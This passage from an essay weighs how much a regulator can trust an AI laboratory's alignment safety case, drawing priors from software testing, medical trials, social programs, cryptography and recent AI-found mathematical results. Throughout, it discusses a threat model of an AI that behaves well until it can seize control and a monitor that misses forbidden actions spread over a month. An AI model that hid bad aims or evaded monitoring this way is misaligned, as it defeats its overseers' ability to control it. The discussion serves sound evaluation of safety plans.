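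Testing alone can't establish this. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. Engineers would therefore have to test it for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than a century.

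Engineers get around this by having good reasons, before the tests begin, to think that the software has no critical faults. Suppose their confidence in this is p. If the software does have a fault, let x be the chance that it would still get through n hours of testing. Once it has passed, the chance that it will run for another 10n hours without failing is

(p + (1 − p)x¹¹) / (p + (1 − p)x)

The engineers don't know x, so they can assume whichever value gives the worst result. The most misleading fault is rare enough to be missed during the tests but common enough to appear soon afterward. With p at 95%, that fault has about a one in five chance of appearing during the tests. The table shows the result for the engineers and for the laboratory's plan after each of the two examinations.

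| Confidence before testing | Worst-case chance of another 10n hours without failure |
|---|---|
| 95% (well-understood software) | 96% |
| 53% (laboratory, better examination) | 62% |
| 18% (laboratory, weaker examination) | 26% |

Someone who knew nothing beforehand would put the same chance at about 9%, so the estimate depends heavily on the engineers' initial confidence. If regulators also extend their approval in stages, as described earlier, Bloomfield and Rushby think about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough.

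They say that this kind of confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are, and how its designers have dealt with them. They mainly discuss conventional systems and leave AI to other papers. The laboratory cannot reach that level of understanding, because its staff know how they trained the system but know far less about how it makes its decisions.

The calculation also assumes that a faulty system is as likely to fail in an hour of testing as in an hour of use. Under objection 12, the system would never fail while it was weak, so x is 1 during the tests. Someone who was 53% confident beforehand should still be 53% confident after a million hours of testing.

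Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that would be surprising unless the claim were true. After many successful tests, another success is expected, so a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the program itself, adds more. A reliable way to read an AI system's aims from its internal workings would give the laboratory this kind of evidence.

Aviation's method has failed too. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software followed a faulty specification and repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

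Engineers' judgment also matters. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, argues that people become good judges of reliability by seeing many similar problems and learning how each turned out. Before trusting an expert who says a product will fail less than once in a billion hours, one would want the expert to have seen several products convincingly achieve that rate, but hardly anyone has.

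Strigini concludes that it is more reasonable to trust an expert who says a system will not be reliable enough than one who says it will, because the first expert has probably seen such failures. This gives the official some reason to weigh an experienced critic's doubts more heavily than an equally experienced defender's confidence. The reason is weaker for alignment than for ordinary software, since neither the critic nor the defender has seen a superhuman system succeed or fail.

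Strigini also thinks experts are fairly good at finding ordinary errors in a design but struggle to find omissions, which they notice mainly when they recognize a pattern of omission from earlier work.

### The Large Hadron Collider: a test that nature had already run

Before turning on the Large Hadron Collider, physicists had to rule out the possibility that it would destroy the Earth. Apart from black holes, the main worries were that a collision might make empty space collapse into a lower-energy state, or create "strange matter" that would convert everything it touched into more strange matter. Their central reply was that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often at much higher energies than any accelerator can reach, without destroying them.

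A good objection to this was that a cosmic ray hits something almost at rest, so whatever it creates flies off at great speed and has little chance to interact, while two beams that meet head-on can leave slow debris, which would be more dangerous. Physicists answered this objection for an earlier American collider by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strange matter from those collisions would slow down, end up in newly forming stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see the explosions. The physicists used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate a risk of less than two in a billion per year.

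Ord and colleagues point out that this calculation takes around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, over a million times the calculated risk.

Physicists at first gave little thought to the black holes an accelerator might make, because they assumed these would evaporate at once. In 2001, two physicists suggested using accelerators to test the theory behind that assumption. Critics asked how safety could depend on a theory that still needed testing. Physicists eventually gave an answer that included the separate arguments, described earlier, covering black holes that did not evaporate. This is a good model for replying to an objection, because they defended the doubtful assumption and also asked what would follow if it was wrong.

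The collider has run for years without harm. This only weakly confirms the safety argument, because even if the risk had been 1%, the Earth would have had a 99% chance of surviving. The stronger evidence is that similar collisions had already occurred many times in nature without disaster. Alignment has no comparable evidence, since no natural process has produced superhuman AI systems and left a record of how they behaved.

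### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the safety case format encourages mistakes, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away the rest. She would have them try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also complained in 2011 that there was very little evidence that safety cases work.

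In 2017, the safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander described a related danger they call probative blindness. An activity such as a hazard review can make people more confident without giving them much information about how safe the system is. If a review could never have changed anyone's mind, the confidence it produces is false assurance. The official could test for this by asking the laboratory which of the twelve objections led it to change the plan, and what finding would have made it stop.

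Haddon-Cave found most of these problems in British military safety cases generally. The safety cases were long and obscure, gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and tended to reach the conclusion the customer wanted. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

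Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and recommended that the military keep them. He wanted them to be shorter, written in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and called "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, similarly advised people writing safety cases to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to say where more work is needed.

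Kelly also listed several traps. One is the "apologetic safety case", which explains why each known defect is acceptable so that nobody has to redesign the system. It typically takes the form "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because of Y". Several of the laboratory's twelve replies could be written that way. Another trap is having too few people with the skill to challenge assumptions, compared with the number who can write the document.

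The defenders are right that the Nimrod safety case was badly made, and that a competent one would probably have prevented the accident. But the critics can fairly reply that three organizations with strong reasons to do it well did it badly, and that the finished document helped to reassure them. Settling the dispute would require comparing similar systems approved with and without safety cases. This would be hard because industries that adopt safety cases usually change their rules, equipment and inspections at the same time.

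Both sides would want the laboratory to do more than its table requires. Leveson would want a serious attempt to prove the plan unsafe, made by people who would gain from succeeding. Haddon-Cave would want a short account of the remaining risks, with objection 12 at the top if the laboratory cannot answer it.

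## The record in medicine and social policy

Engineers seldom count the safety arguments that held up, so the official can't use their record to estimate how often a plausible plan works. The records in medicine and social policy are more useful. Experts in both fields have backed treatments and programs for sensible reasons, and researchers have later tested many of them in randomized trials, which use chance to decide who gets the treatment. The official can use the share that worked as a rough prior.

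### The heart-rhythm drugs

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, and they are about four times as likely to die as survivors who don't have them. In the 1980s, doctors had two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed extra beats better than the older drugs and had milder side effects. In *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, DeMets and Friedman describe a widespread belief that the drugs should therefore save lives.

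Doctors had reasons to doubt this. Earlier trials had not shown that drugs of this general kind prevented deaths. Extra beats might also be only a sign of a damaged heart, not a cause of death. And the drugs could themselves cause dangerous heart rhythms. The label acknowledged this last risk and left doctors to judge whether the benefits outweighed it, but advertisements in medical journals played it down, according to Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, report that the manufacturers' earlier records on more than 3,000 patients gave no sign of a lethal effect.

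One warning never reached the doctors. The cardiologist John Hampton recalls in the James Lind Library that his team tested a related drug, lorcainide, in the early 1980s. The drug suppressed the abnormal rhythms, but 9 of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with 1 of the 47 who took a placebo. The team had not set out to compare deaths, and it attributed the difference to chance. If lorcainide had no effect on deaths, the drug group would have had at least nine of the ten deaths less than 1% of the time. Several journals rejected the paper, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results were not published until 1993.

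In 1987, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test whether the benefit was real. Patients first tried the drugs, and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% could continue. The investigators then randomly assigned each of them to keep taking the drug that had suppressed their extra beats or to take a placebo. The investigators had planned to test only for a benefit, but an independent monitoring board added a statistical boundary for harm before it saw any results.

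In September 1988, the board saw 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. It thought the numbers were too small to act on and chose not to learn which group was taking the drugs. By the following spring, after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients (7.7%) on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 (3.0%) on placebo (*Preliminary report*, 1989). The board stopped that part of the trial in April 1989, when more than 200,000 Americans were taking the two drugs. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial for two more years, until the board found that it too was causing sudden deaths. In the first two weeks of treatment, there were 17 on moricizine and 3 on placebo.

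The doctors who prescribed the drugs were wrong to dismiss the risk, which was on the label. But the critics could not have explained all of the harm. Even the final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), could not explain how the drugs had killed people.

Medical researchers call a measurement like the number of extra beats a surrogate outcome because it stands in for the outcome that matters. In this trial, every patient had passed the surrogate test before the comparison began, and the drugs still more than doubled the death rate. Most of the tests available to the laboratory also use surrogates. For example, the share of planted errors that its overseer catches stands in for the share of real errors it would catch in work that no person can check. Doctors could count deaths in a trial and find out that their surrogate was misleading, but the laboratory has no equivalent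 check.

### How often trials overturn medical practice

The heart drugs are one famous failure, but the official needs to know how often established practices fail. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found the practice no better than a lesser treatment, which the researchers call a reversal. Another 138 (38%) confirmed that the practice was better, and 79 were inconclusive.

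*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) is a larger count that found a lower rate of reversal. It identified 396 reversals and reports these as 13% of the 3,017 trials in its sample, but 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which can't be reversed. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the rate was 24%.

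Many of the reversed practices had a plausible mechanism and official support. For example, national guidelines recommended long compression stockings for stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings got clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't. Problems such as skin damage were also more common with the stockings, at 5% compared with 1%.

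These rates probably overstate how much of medicine is useless, because researchers have more reason to test a practice that somebody doubts than one like setting a broken leg. But one trial doesn't always settle a question. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* cites a review of 158 practices in intensive care. Researchers had tried to reproduce the original result for only 66 of them, and in 56% of those the new result was inconsistent with the original.

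Only about one in ten of the drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Like the laboratory's plan, these drugs have a good theory and encouraging early tests behind them but have not yet faced the decisive test. The success rate was much higher in Prasad and colleagues' sample, where 756 of the 981 studies of new practices (77%) found that the new practice beat the existing standard. That sample is less like the plan, because a new treatment usually gets a large trial only after it has done well in smaller ones, and journals prefer to publish successes.

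### Social programs

In the 1980s, the sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law" that the expected measured effect of any large social program is zero. He added a "stainless steel law" that better studies are more likely to find no effect. In *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) admitted that he had based the laws on his impressions and that nobody should take them seriously as first stated. Some programs clearly worked, but he still believed that most evaluations found little or no effect.

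The best data come from large trials of programs that Congress had already authorized, such as Head Start for young children and Job Corps for unemployed young people. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews program evaluations, counts 13 such trials. In 11 of them, the program had either no significant effect on its main targets or a small effect that soon faded. The other two programs (15%) succeeded, one with a modest effect and one with a sizable effect. With so few trials, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 45%.

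Other counts are similar. An earlier review of ten large federal trials, which probably overlaps with this one, found a meaningful effect in only one of them. Giving Compass reports that about 75% of job and training programs had weak effects or none in trials commissioned by the US Department of Labor with results between 1992 and 2013. In *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, Brown (2023) calls the iron law somewhat overstated but agrees that failures far outnumber successes.

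Poor delivery can explain some of this, but not all of it. In Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail*, the economist Jeffrey Liebman points to admired programs that disappointed even when they were delivered carefully. One was a New Jersey program that gave intensive support to patients who used hospitals heavily. Another was the South Carolina expansion of Nurse-Family Partnership, a program near the top of almost every list of well-evidenced programs.

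A program that works can also seem to fail. Liebman notes that people in the control group may get similar help elsewhere, or that researchers may be unable to measure some benefits.

### From journals to governments

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a clearer letter or a timely reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges published in academic journals with 126 trials by two of the largest American "nudge units", which test nudges for governments. The trials covered 23 million people and were all the trials the two units had run, so the sample included the failures.

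The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in studies published in journals, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that about 70% of the gap came from selective publication, made worse by small studies. A small study's result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is large, so if journals favor significant results, they will publish mostly exaggerated ones. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest of the gap.

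The laboratory's replies could have the same problem if they rely on published experiments with current models. A researcher whose monitor missed every forbidden action may never have written up the experiment. The official should ask the laboratory for all its tests, including the abandoned ones.

### Whether experts can pick the winners

If experts could tell good designs from bad ones in advance, their approval would be strong evidence for a plan. The evidence from forecasting studies on whether they can is mixed.

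In a 2018 study, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid online workers to alternately press two keys for ten minutes, and tested whether various payments and messages made them press faster. They asked 208 academic experts to predict the results of 15 of these treatments. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank did no better than the others. Non-experts made larger errors in predicting the size of the effects, but ranked the treatments from worst to best just as well as the experts.

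Experts did badly at the more practical task of predicting what gets people to exercise. In a 2021 megastudy, Katherine Milkman and colleagues had 30 scientists design 54 programs to increase exercise, and tested them all at once on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programs significantly increased gym visits while they ran, but only 8% had a measurable effect afterward. Outside judges, including professors of public health, could not predict which programs would work best.

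Forecasters seem to do well when they have seen many similar results, which fits Strigini's view of expert judgment. Most of those who predicted the nudge units' results expected effects that were too large, but DellaVigna and Linos found that people who worked on nudges professionally were almost perfectly calibrated. However, the official has to judge a single plan, and someone who knows the average effect of a nudge may not know which nudge will work.

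AI systems can learn from far more past results than any person can. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments in the United States. The correlation between its predictions and the real effects was 0.85, and it was no lower for experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained. The predictions were less accurate for large studies of practical interventions, but still at least comparable to those of human experts. Models have improved a lot since then, so today's would probably do better.

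An AI forecaster might therefore help the official with replies about questions similar to those in past experiments, such as whether staff will just agree with the overseer (objection 2). Neither people nor AI have past results to learn from for objection 12, that the system behaves well until it can seize control. If the judges of the twelve replies are no better at recognizing a sound plan than Milkman's judges were at recognizing a good exercise program, their approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change the official's confidence.

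### Which record should supply the prior

To get a prior from past cases, the official has to decide which cases count as similar, a group statisticians call a reference class. The table shows how much the choice matters. Its last two columns show the prior updated by the weaker and better examinations described earlier, which have likelihood ratios of about 2 and 10.

| Reference class | Share that succeeded | After the weaker examination | After the better examination |
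|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering human trials | about 10% | 18% | 53% |
| Large federal social programs | 15% | 26% | 64% |
| Job and training programs | about 25% | 40% | 77% |
| Established medical practices | 38% | 55% | 86% |
| New treatments in a leading journal | 77% | 87% | 97% |

The bottom two rows match the laboratory's plan poorly, because doctors had already used the established practices on patients and most of the new treatments had passed earlier trials. The top three rows suggest a prior of 10% to 25% for a design that its developers believe in but nobody has yet tested decisively.

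The figures in the last two columns may be too high, because they could count the same evidence twice. Before Congress paid for a program, somebody had usually raised objections to it and somebody else had answered them, so the 15% is the success rate of programs that had already survived this process. If the process was about as good as the weaker examination, the official should replace it with the better one rather than count both. The ratio would then be 5 instead of 10, and the result 47% instead of 64%. But the overlap may be small, because few of these programs faced critics whose whole job was to find flaws in them.

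An optimist about alignment could argue for a prior above 25% because the programs that researchers tested were not a random sample. Rossi joked in the "zinc law" of *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* that only programs likely to fail get evaluated. Developers also have much more control over an AI system than a government has over the people in a job program. They can change its training, retest it the same day and repeat this many times. Leike reports that fairly simple changes to training nearly eliminated one kind of misbehavior, and social programs rarely produce results like that.

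A pessimist could reply that the trials set a very low bar for success. A typical nudge in the government trials changed what 14 people in 1,000 did, and that counts as working. The laboratory's plan has to work for every copy of the system, every time it has an opportunity to do serious harm. Unlike a patient taking medicine, a misaligned system might also try to defeat the plan by looking for gaps in it. Rossi thought social programs failed mainly because no science was good enough to design them with, and the science of superhuman AI is newer than sociology.

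The optimist's case is stronger for the first five replies in the laboratory's table, but the pessimist's is stronger for the last three, where developers can't test and revise. The plan needs all twelve replies.

The failures in the trials were mostly harmless. A job program that does nothing wastes money, for example, but an alignment plan that does nothing could be catastrophic. This difference doesn't change how often plans work, so it shouldn't change the prior. In Ord and colleagues' formula, it raises the chance of catastrophe if the plan is unsound, so the official needs more confidence before going ahead.

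People can also generalize too far from a past result. The heart-drug trial tested people who had recently had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then applied the trial's result to patients with other heart conditions, without direct evidence. A critic who rejects every plan for AI oversight because one failed could be making the same mistake.

An official who can't decide between reference classes can average them. Suppose the official thinks the plan is equally likely to belong with the job programs, which have a 25% success rate, or with a group that has a 1% success rate. The prior is then 13%, nearly all of it from the chance that the job programs are the right comparison. A prior near 1% is justified only if the official is almost sure that they are the wrong one. To justify a prior of 50%, the official would need a group of untested designs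 in which half succeeded, and none of the top three groups in the table comes close.

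## Mathematics and cryptography: beliefs that survived years of attack

Most of the treatments and programs in those trials had never faced critics determined to find their flaws. Cryptographers, who design methods of secret communication, attack each other's designs for years, and a successful attack is hard to dispute. Mathematicians also spend decades trying to settle old conjectures, and in 2026 AI systems settled an unusual number of them. Both fields show how much confidence a claim deserves after surviving years of expert criticism.

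### An encryption scheme that lasted eleven years

A large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. In 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began to compare possible replacements. One was SIKE, which used a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo had published in 2011.

SIKE relies on isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another. Each user keeps an isogeny secret and publishes the curve it leads to. Working out the isogeny from the curves alone seemed too slow to be practical. But users also have to publish where the isogeny sends certain points, because the two sides need that information to arrive at the same key.

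In early July 2022, NIST kept SIKE in the competition for a fourth round. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack uses a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. The attacker guesses the first part of the secret isogeny, then uses the published points to glue two curves into a more complicated object and transform it step by step. If the guess was right, then by Kani's theorem the object should split back into two curves at the end. This almost never happens after a wrong guess, so the attacker can confirm the secret one piece at a time. Jao told Ars Technica that the attack needed no new mathematics and that someone could have noticed it at any time.

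Critics had come close in 2017, when Christophe Petit used the extra points to break variants of the scheme with unusual settings. Other researchers later extended the attack, but none of these attacks worked on SIKE's own settings, so its defenders could truthfully reply that they did not apply. The laboratory's reply to objection 4 could fail in the same way. A monitor that examines whole days of activity may catch the splitting that critics described but miss a forbidden action spread over a month.

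### What one round of attacks was worth

SIKE is one famous failure, but NIST's competition also has a record of the designs that survived. NIST accepted 69 candidates for the first round, which lasted just over a year. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein counted the candidates that researchers had since shown to fall short of the required security.

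| | Broken in the first round | Survived the first round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be too weak by 2023 | 21 | 12 | 33 |
| Not known to be too weak | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| **Total** | **21** | **48** | **69** |

A quarter of the designs that survived the first round failed later. Surviving was still good evidence, because 75% of the survivors were adequate, compared with 52% of all the designs. All 36 of the designs that still looked adequate had survived, compared with 12 of the 33 weak ones (36%), so the likelihood ratio was 2.75. Surviving an examination of that quality would raise the official's confidence from 10% to 23%.

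The true ratio may be lower, because some of the 36 may have flaws that nobody has found. If ten of them do, the ratio falls to about 2, the same as for the weaker examination described earlier. Yet these attackers were specialists who could win recognition by breaking a rival's design, and they could test their attacks on a computer.

### What a security proof covers

SIKE had a security proof showing that anyone who could break the full scheme could also find the secret isogeny from the published curves and points. A security proof shows that a certain kind of attacker will fail if a certain problem is hard. Castryck and Decru showed that the problem was easy, so the proof was still correct but no longer gave any reason to think SIKE was secure.

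Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007) that people read too much into security proofs. One of their examples is OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published with a proof in 1994. About seven years later, after OAEP had become part of an industry standard, Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof. Other researchers then found a valid proof for OAEP with RSA, but it gave a weaker guarantee.

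Even a valid proof may guarantee very little. Koblitz and Menezes examined a pseudorandom number generator whose security proof applied only to sufficiently large parameters. When they used the parameters recommended in practice, the proof ruled out only attackers with less than one step of computing time.

A proof also covers only the attacks included in its model. The proof for OAEP did not cover error messages. In 2001, James Manger showed that an attacker could read a message protected by OAEP with about a thousand queries to a server, if the server let the attacker distinguish one kind of decryption error from another.

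A more worrying case is HMQV, a key-agreement method that Hugo Krawczyk published in 2005. An older method required users to check each other's public keys, but Krawczyk dropped this check because his security proof seemed to make it unnecessary. Menezes then found a mistake in the proof, along with attacks that the check would have stopped. The laboratory could likewise lose a safeguard it needs if it rechecked fewer of the overseer's decisions because the twelve replies were so convincing.

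The criticism annoyed many theorists. Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood what theoretical cryptography is for. Other defenders said mistakes in proofs are a reason to check proofs more carefully, and that writing a proof forces designers to state exactly what they assume and what they mean by "secure". They have a good point. Shoup could find the gap in OAEP only because there was a written proof to check, and attackers also knew from SIKE's proof which problem they needed to solve.

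The laboratory's table doesn't have this advantage. In reply to objection 12, the laboratory says that good conduct will be a settled part of the system's character by the time the system is strong enough to seize control. The laboratory doesn't state what would have to be true for this to happen, so critics cannot attack the assumption directly.

### Designs that held

Some designs have survived far longer than SIKE. Robert McEliece published an encryption scheme in 1978, and researchers took 30 years to break the key size he had suggested. Larger keys restored its security. The US government adopted the cipher AES in 2001. Ten years later, cryptographers found an attack on its smallest version that was about four times faster than trying every key, but the attack would still take far too long to be practical.

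Attacks on these two designs improved gradually, so users had time to choose longer keys. The best known attacks on SIKE also improved slowly, until a new one made every key size unsafe. A record of gradual improvement is therefore reassuring only about the kinds of attack that produced it.

Engineers can also plan for a sudden failure. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real internet traffic in 2019, they combined it with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both. The laboratory's second line of defense protects less, because the overseer and the monitor both depend on results from weaker AI systems.

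### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists had a similar experience in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is about a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition offers three ways to satisfy it, such as "A is true, B is false or C is true". The task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method needs exponentially many steps, at least 2^(cn) for some fixed number c above zero.

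The main evidence was a long, failed search for methods much faster than brute force. In *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, Beame (2024) told students that assumptions of this kind seemed reasonable because the best methods barely improved on brute force after more than 50 years of work.

An OpenAI model found a method that refutes the hypothesis. The exponent in the method's running time grows roughly like n × log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both companies had their results checked in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs.

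Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that two researchers posted simpler versions of the refutation within days and that another simpler refutation had appeared by late November. So people could understand the flaw in the hypothesis, whereas Stanford's unconceived alternatives might have been beyond human understanding. But simplifying a known proof is much easier than finding the first one, so this doesn't show that people would have found the flaw soon.

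Many other results had the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard", and their conclusions all lost support at the same time. For example, researchers had used ETH to argue that the obvious method of finding k mutually connected points in a network was essentially the best. Fortnow points out that such conclusions may still be true. Several of the laboratory's replies would likewise lose support together if results from weaker systems did not carry over to stronger ones.

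In practice, the refutation changes very little so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the best version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every choice unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions). No computer could store such a puzzle. An alignment plan could likewise have a flaw that never matters in real use. But Szeider could calculate the size at which the refutation begins to matter, and nobody can do that for a flaw in the laboratory's plan.

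Experts had also differed in their confidence. ETH has a stronger version, called SETH, which was refuted along with it. Ryan Williams, a leading researcher on these questions, had said for years that SETH was probably false. The official should find out whether any respected expert expects the laboratory's plan to fail, even if most do not.

### The exponent that was neither 2 nor 2.37

The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n^3 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. By 2024, researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer has n^2 entries. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

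On October 2, 2026, OpenAI released a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and several mathematicians soon found their own proofs. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which passed two checking programs. For matrices with a million rows, n^2.25 is about 32 times n^2.

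People who believe the exponent is 2 could say that nobody had found an obstacle to it in more than 50 years. The best lower bounds that Maier cites showed only that the work must be at least some constant multiple of n^2, such as 2.5n^2, which doesn't rule out an exponent of 2. But it is very hard to prove that no fast method exists, so researchers would probably have failed to find an obstacle whether or not there was one. Dawid and colleagues gave a similar warning about failed searches for rival theories. The official has the same reason for caution about objection 12, because critics would find it hard to prove that a system is waiting for its chance even if it is.

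Other people drew the opposite conclusion from the failed search, that progress had stopped near 2.37 because no better method existed, and they were also wrong.

### Beliefs that turned out to be true

The Riemann hypothesis, which had survived since 1859, states that all the important zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed lie on a single line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that an independent check found no errors.

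Most mathematicians had expected the hypothesis to be true, and they had more evidence than failed attempts to refute it. They had calculated more than ten trillion zeros, all on the line. But calculations like these can mislead. In every case anyone has computed, a standard formula slightly overestimates the number of primes up to a given size. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the formula must sometimes underestimate the number, and mathematicians now expect the first such case near 10^316. The laboratory's tests on weaker systems could mislead the official in the same way if the system's behavior changes only beyond the range anyone can test.

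Some experts correctly judged what was true but misjudged what anyone could prove. OpenAI had already proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in October. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result was "complete science fiction".

The history of the Riemann hypothesis also shows that a true claim can have many bad arguments for it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that attempted proofs had appeared every year and almost all were wrong. An alignment proposal is more like one of these attempted proofs than like the hypothesis. Even if some way of aligning superhuman AI exists, a laboratory still has to show that it has found one.

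### How often the experts were wrong

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 78 of the 372 results OpenAI released in early October (21%) were counterexamples. This count comes closer than individual examples do to showing how often experts' long-held beliefs are false.

This figure does not measure how often experts were wrong, because they may have already suspected that a statement was false before someone found a counterexample. Experts were divided on the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. The specialist Arno van den Essen published a paper in 1997 titled *To believe or not to believe*. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with Claude, in July 2026. The proof that the matrix exponent is 9/4 contradicted what many experts believed, but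 a count of counterexamples could easily leave it out because it is a general proof.

Many researchers had also expected that nobody could compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool for analyzing signals, in fundamentally fewer than n log n steps. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) discusses an OpenAI method that does very slightly better, but does not expect anyone to use it in practice soon.

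Measuring the experts' error rate would require a record of what they expected before each problem was solved, and no such record seems to exist. The solved problems are also an unusual sample, since OpenAI's model solved only 372 of the about 4,000 it was given. The share of counterexamples among them overstates the share of false conjectures in the whole group if false conjectures are easier to settle than true ones, and understates it if they are harder.

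This count would give the official too generous a prior for the laboratory's plan, even if well-studied conjectures are usually true. Mathematicians usually propose a conjecture because it fits many cases they can check completely, while the laboratory has never seen a superhuman system behave well.

### A vague claim, a short search and a stronger attacker

ETH is a precise statement, so everyone could agree on what would refute it. Hardly anyone can dismiss a refutation that a computer has checked, so the rate of wrongful dismissal is close to zero. The failures with ETH and the matrix exponent were almost entirely failures of coverage, meaning that critics had not found the flaw. The official also has to worry about wrongful dismissal, because "the system will act as its developers intend" is too vague to refute in this way, and a correct critic may have only an argument to show the judges.

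Computer checking would not remove this difficulty. People still have to confirm that the formal statement in a Lean proof means what they intend, as Rubinstein did for the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has written a formal statement of what it means for an AI system to act as its developers want, so the laboratory has nothing equivalent to prove.

The laboratory's plan has also had far less scrutiny. ETH lasted 27 years and SIKE's method lasted 11, and many specialists worked on each. A few months of review should give the official less confidence than either record would, unless the reviewers are much better at finding flaws or the plan is much easier to examine.

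An optimist could reply that mathematicians hold their claims to an unusually strict standard. ETH was a claim about every possible method, including methods useful only for puzzles too large to exist, while the laboratory's plan has to work only for the systems it builds. This is an advantage if the system is not trying to defeat the plan, because it may never encounter the rare case where the plan fails.

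But if the system does have bad aims, it will be looking for that case. The AI systems that refuted ETH found something that human experts had missed for decades, and a system that does research better than any human could likewise find flaws in the laboratory's safeguards that experts had missed. The official therefore needs to know how likely critics are to find the flaws such a system could exploit, and their success at finding flaws that other people could exploit is a poor guide to that.

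## What happened to alignment proposals after they were argued for

Nobody has decisively tested a proposal for aligning superhuman AI, so alignment researchers can't count successes and failures as cryptographers can. But three well-known proposals have been open to criticism for four to ten years, and for each we can compare the objections its defenders answered at the start with the ones that later caused problems for it.

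### The off-switch game

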